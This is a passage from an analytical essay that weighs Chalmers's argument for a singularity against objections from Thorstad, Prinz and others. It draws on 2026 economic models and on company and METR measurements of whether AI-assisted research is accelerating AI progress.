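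No single year can prove the argument wrong either. Good's and Vinge's forecasts could each fail on a known date. Vinge also named a warning sign that might appear sooner. If machines could never match the brain, he expected hardware progress to level off early in the 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work. Chalmers's first premise has no comparable deadline or warning sign. If there is still no human-level AI in 2100, he can say that centuries have not yet passed. He accepts that the long history of failed predictions should make people more cautious, but further failures before about 2300 would not contradict him outright.

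That changes once human-level AI exists, because the next two premises allow only decades for more intelligent systems to follow. If people built human-level AI in 2035 and nothing more intelligent had appeared by 2135, even though no war, ban or loss of interest had prevented it, the claim that AI+ follows soon after AI would be false. Chalmers's defenders could still blame a shortage of resources, but they would have to explain why it had lasted a century.

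## Whether human-level machines would lead to far more intelligent ones

Without arrival dates, Chalmers's argument rests on two steps. The first is from human-level machines (AI) to machines more intelligent than any person (AI+), and the second is from AI+ to machines as far above people as people are above mice (AI++). Both steps depend on how easily people or machines can improve an intelligent machine, and on whether improving it gets harder as it gets better.

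### Extending the method that produced AI

Chalmers calls a method of making intelligent systems "extendible" if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. He argues that if an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend it, and that extending it will produce AI+. He treats both claims as following from the definition, so his step from AI to AI+ depends on whether the method that produces AI will be extendible.

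David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" argues that biological reproduction, the usual way of making human-level intelligence, can't obviously be improved to produce greater intelligence. Software is more promising, because programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

Brain emulation is his main reason for expecting human-level AI, but it poses a problem for his argument because a better emulation is only a more faithful copy. He answers that emulated brains running on fast hardware, or working in large groups, would help researchers find an extendible method. That is plausible, but it would still require a separate discovery.

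His definitions also leave a gap, because AI only has to match an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one. A small improvement to an average machine would make it only slightly better than average, so engineers might have to extend the method several times to reach AI+. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says that a small, finite amount of extension is enough. This doesn't follow from his definitions, but he is probably right, since the range of intelligence among humans looks narrow compared with the range from mice to humans.

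Someone could reject the step by claiming that humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Either would be a remarkable coincidence. Igor Aleksander argued that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can take a different route from human intelligence. Engineers have repeatedly improved language models without a complete theory of the human mind or of the models, which supports his reply.

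The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that it wouldn't need to do so to create a more intelligent one. If people belong to the same class as ordinary computers, that class already includes everything from mice to Einstein, and nothing suggests that Einstein was its most intelligent possible member.

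A more practical worry is that machines learn much of what they know from people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They write that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and that people may struggle to demonstrate anything useful to a system better than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers avoid this problem by letting a model make its own attempts and rewarding the ones that succeed. In biology, a model may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. The step to AI+ therefore looks well supported for work that a computer can check, but much less so for other work.

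### How the gains add up

To argue that AI+ would lead to AI++, Chalmers describes a series of machines in which each builds the next, starting with AI₀, which builds AI₁, the first AI+. Suppose AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀. If that also makes it 10% better at designing intelligence, it can build AI₂, a machine 10% more intelligent than AI₁, which was the best AI₀ could build. The same reasoning then applies to AI₂.

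This assumption is the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is δ times as intelligent as its creator, n generations multiply the starting level by δⁿ. Chalmers takes 100 times human intelligence as an example of AI++. The number of generations needed to reach it is

n = log 100 / log δ

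With δ at 1.1, this gives 48.3, so the 49th generation passes the target. The result changes completely if the gains grow or shrink along the way:

| Gains, starting at 10% | Intelligence compared with the starting level |
|---|---|
| Each a tenth larger than the last | Passes 100 times after 20 generations |
| Always 10% | Passes 100 times after 49 generations |
| Each a tenth smaller than the last | Never exceeds about 2.65 times |
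| Each half the last | Never exceeds about 1.21 times |

Chalmers himself raised the last case, in which each gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on) and the gains soon become negligible. Even with a first gain of 20%, intelligence would never exceed about 1.46 times its starting level.

Even if intelligence has no ceiling, whether machines become far more intelligent in practice depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose the gain in each generation is 10% divided by the generation's number: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence would eventually pass any level, but reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations.

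The number of generations also does not determine how many years they take. If a generation takes a day, 49 of them take seven weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can last three months or more. At three months each, 49 generations take about twelve years. At two years each, they take 98 years, too long for Chalmers's claim that AI++ follows within decades. He supports that claim by assuming that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain, but even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person has to wait for a training run to finish.

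"100 times as intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to scales that match people's intuitions closely enough for the resulting machines to count as far more intelligent than humans.

His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that Alan Turing's design ability was only a relatively small amount above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. He infers that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and that the next increase would be well above 10%.

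The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That answers the objection logically, but it leaves open whether such generations will exist. Chalmers agreed that this was the real issue. He wrote that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

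### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) expresses some sympathy with people who doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity, or that machines will ever have much of it. For the sake of argument, he grants that it is a single quantity and that machines could have a lot of it, because he thinks the case for a singularity fails on its assumptions about growth alone.

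He objects that the Turing example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns won't diminish over dozens of generations. He also objects that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but didn't design computers. Both objections are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no support from Chalmers's paper.

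Thorstad then gives five reasons to expect growth to slow:

- A claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the whole is only ten times as fast.
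- Physical limits intervene. The transistors on the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be absurd to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Part of this case addresses a stronger claim than Chalmers makes. Thorstad discusses a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Chalmers allows decades, and even growth of 10% a year would multiply intelligence by 100 in 49 years. His argument still requires that growth to continue for the whole period, so the points about ideas and bottlenecks apply to it too.

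Thorstad's best example of ideas becoming harder to find is the computer chip. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But over those 43 years the number doubled about 21 times, which is roughly a two-million-fold increase. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their number could have grown much more than eighteenfold. Better chips don't multiply human researchers in this way, so a falling return per human researcher doesn't show that research done by machines would slow down.

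This reply has its own limits, because two million copies of a researcher would duplicate much of each other's work and would still need factories and laboratories. Thorstad is also right that new ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, whoever does the research. The dispute is over whether the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automating software and hardware research quickly enough could produce an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. They admit that nobody has data on which tasks those would be or how much they would slow the rest.

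Physical limits will eventually end any growth, but Thorstad doesn't show that they would end it near the human level. Chalmers expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and sees little reason to think the brain is close to the physical limits. Transistors can't shrink below the size of an atom, but that limits only one way of building computers, and researchers could still improve the programs.

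Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But those ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. The survey's results for weather forecasting and protein folding don't have this problem, so they are better evidence for him.

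Chalmers had also argued, against McDermott, that a large change doesn't require better designs. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Even if it thought no better than a person, he argued, it would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs. But fitting five years into one second requires a speed-up of about 160 million times, before counting the hundreds of colleagues. The project also had to enrich uranium, which faster thinking doesn't speed up. The prospect of many fast machines is a good reason to expect something important even if designs stop improving, but not to expect machines to get all the way to AI++.

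### Prinz and the singularity that has already happened

Prinz argues in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, the singularity would already exist. As Chalmers reports the argument, which borrows from Bostrom, superintelligent machines could simulate enormous numbers of beings like us. If such machines are likely, simulated people probably far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated and our creators are already superintelligent. Prinz adds that these creators would probably destroy us before we built superintelligent machines that could threaten them.

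Chalmers has some sympathy with Bostrom's reasoning but doubts its conclusion. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, leave them running overnight and collect the statistics later, much as scientists do now. Simulated people would pose little danger to creators who weren't watching them, so the creators would have no reason to destroy them.

Prinz's charge does little to weaken Chalmers's argument even without that reply. The conclusion Prinz draws is surprising but not contradictory, and it requires claims that Chalmers's premises don't include, such as that superintelligent machines would want to simulate people like us. If some machine had already become superintelligent, that would confirm that intelligence can grow that far. At most, Prinz gives a reason to expect a defeater, the destruction of our world, before we reach superintelligence ourselves.

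### Estimating the returns

Chalmers and Thorstad had little evidence about AI research itself. Since then, AI systems have begun doing some of it. The results bear mainly on the proportionality thesis, though the systems have not reached the human level at which Chalmers's argument starts. But Chalmers noted that a less capable system could in principle begin the process if it could help design a better one.

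Economists have put the question in a form they can measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same ability, and let E be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of A is

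g = E^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of human researchers is fixed, E stays the same while A rises, so growth slows down. This is Thorstad's pond.

If machines do all the research, a doubling of A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so E doubles too. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

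If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many would be complete in less than four years. That is impossible, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Chan and colleagues, 2026) treats such a result as the point where the model breaks down rather than a prediction. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and progress slows without ever stopping.

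Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data to estimate r at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

This is much better support for proportional returns than the example of Turing, but "nothing else got in the way" is a large assumption. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on computers, and nobody yet knows whether those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues say that if they must, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an explosion.

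Several of the paper's authors have a stake in its conclusion. Pachocki, Clark and the economist Anton Korinek hold positions at OpenAI or Anthropic, companies that benefit when investors expect AI to improve dramatically. Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic post that supplies some of the paper's evidence. Hinton and Bengio have warned about the dangers of AI for years. On the other hand, the paper urges governments to consider mandatory reporting and independent inspection of AI companies, which those companies would have to pay for.

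### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The estimates of r apply to a future in which machines do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI's present help is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or computing power. They multiply three numbers and check whether the result is greater than 1:

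- the return to research, or how fast efficiency grows compared with research effort
- the increase in research effort that comes from a more capable AI
- the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and the main research inputs have each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and on that scale the last number is about 6.5. For the three numbers to multiply to at least 1, the middle number must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so the loop is not yet strong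 enough to sustain itself, though they say it has been getting stronger.

The result is fragile. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, as in one estimate they list, and everything else is unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the 9% exceeds. They could also be wrong in the other direction, because research effort has probably grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

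Cunningham works at METR, which also helped to fund the paper. METR assesses the risks of advanced AI, and a finding that acceleration is not yet sustaining itself does little to make that work seem more important. In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called their numbers "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham's paper for this, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

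Even a loop that passes the threshold may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the resources at the start, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

They also distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. The narrow ones could accelerate by themselves, because computers are good at problems with a clear score. Machines could then become superhuman at building machines like themselves while remaining mediocre at much else. Such machines would not be what Chalmers means by AI++.

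### Measurements inside the companies

Companies have published more about how much of their research AI does than about how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Anthropic sells the system that writes the code, and its figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, because a team whose AI writes 80% of the code may spend longer checking it or waiting for experiments.

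OpenAI's published spending figures have the same weakness. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a company chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that a steep rise beginning in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI sells agents too, and the chart doesn't measure what researchers discovered.

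METR has tried to measure discovery more directly, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4.4% each. Estimates from two leading contributors and an AI model METR consulted suggest that a 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. That amount would pay for about a 4% gain by people, but the models made only small contributions.

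Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Many observers have noticed that such agents mostly take the low-hanging fruit, the improvements that are easy to find. If agents can find only those, they would bring a burst of improvements, and then progress would slow. Agents that could also find harder improvements would speed up progress for much longer, but the two cases might look the same for the first few months.

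METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years is the newest result, and the strongest sign so far that AI's help is making a difference. It may mean that Cunningham's 9% is already out of date. But a doubling of speed would not be enough for an explosion. If AI made research twice as fast and then gave no further help, every later advance would arrive in half the time, but the pace would not rise again. The proportionality thesis holds only if the systems that come out of this faster research speed up the next round by at least as much.
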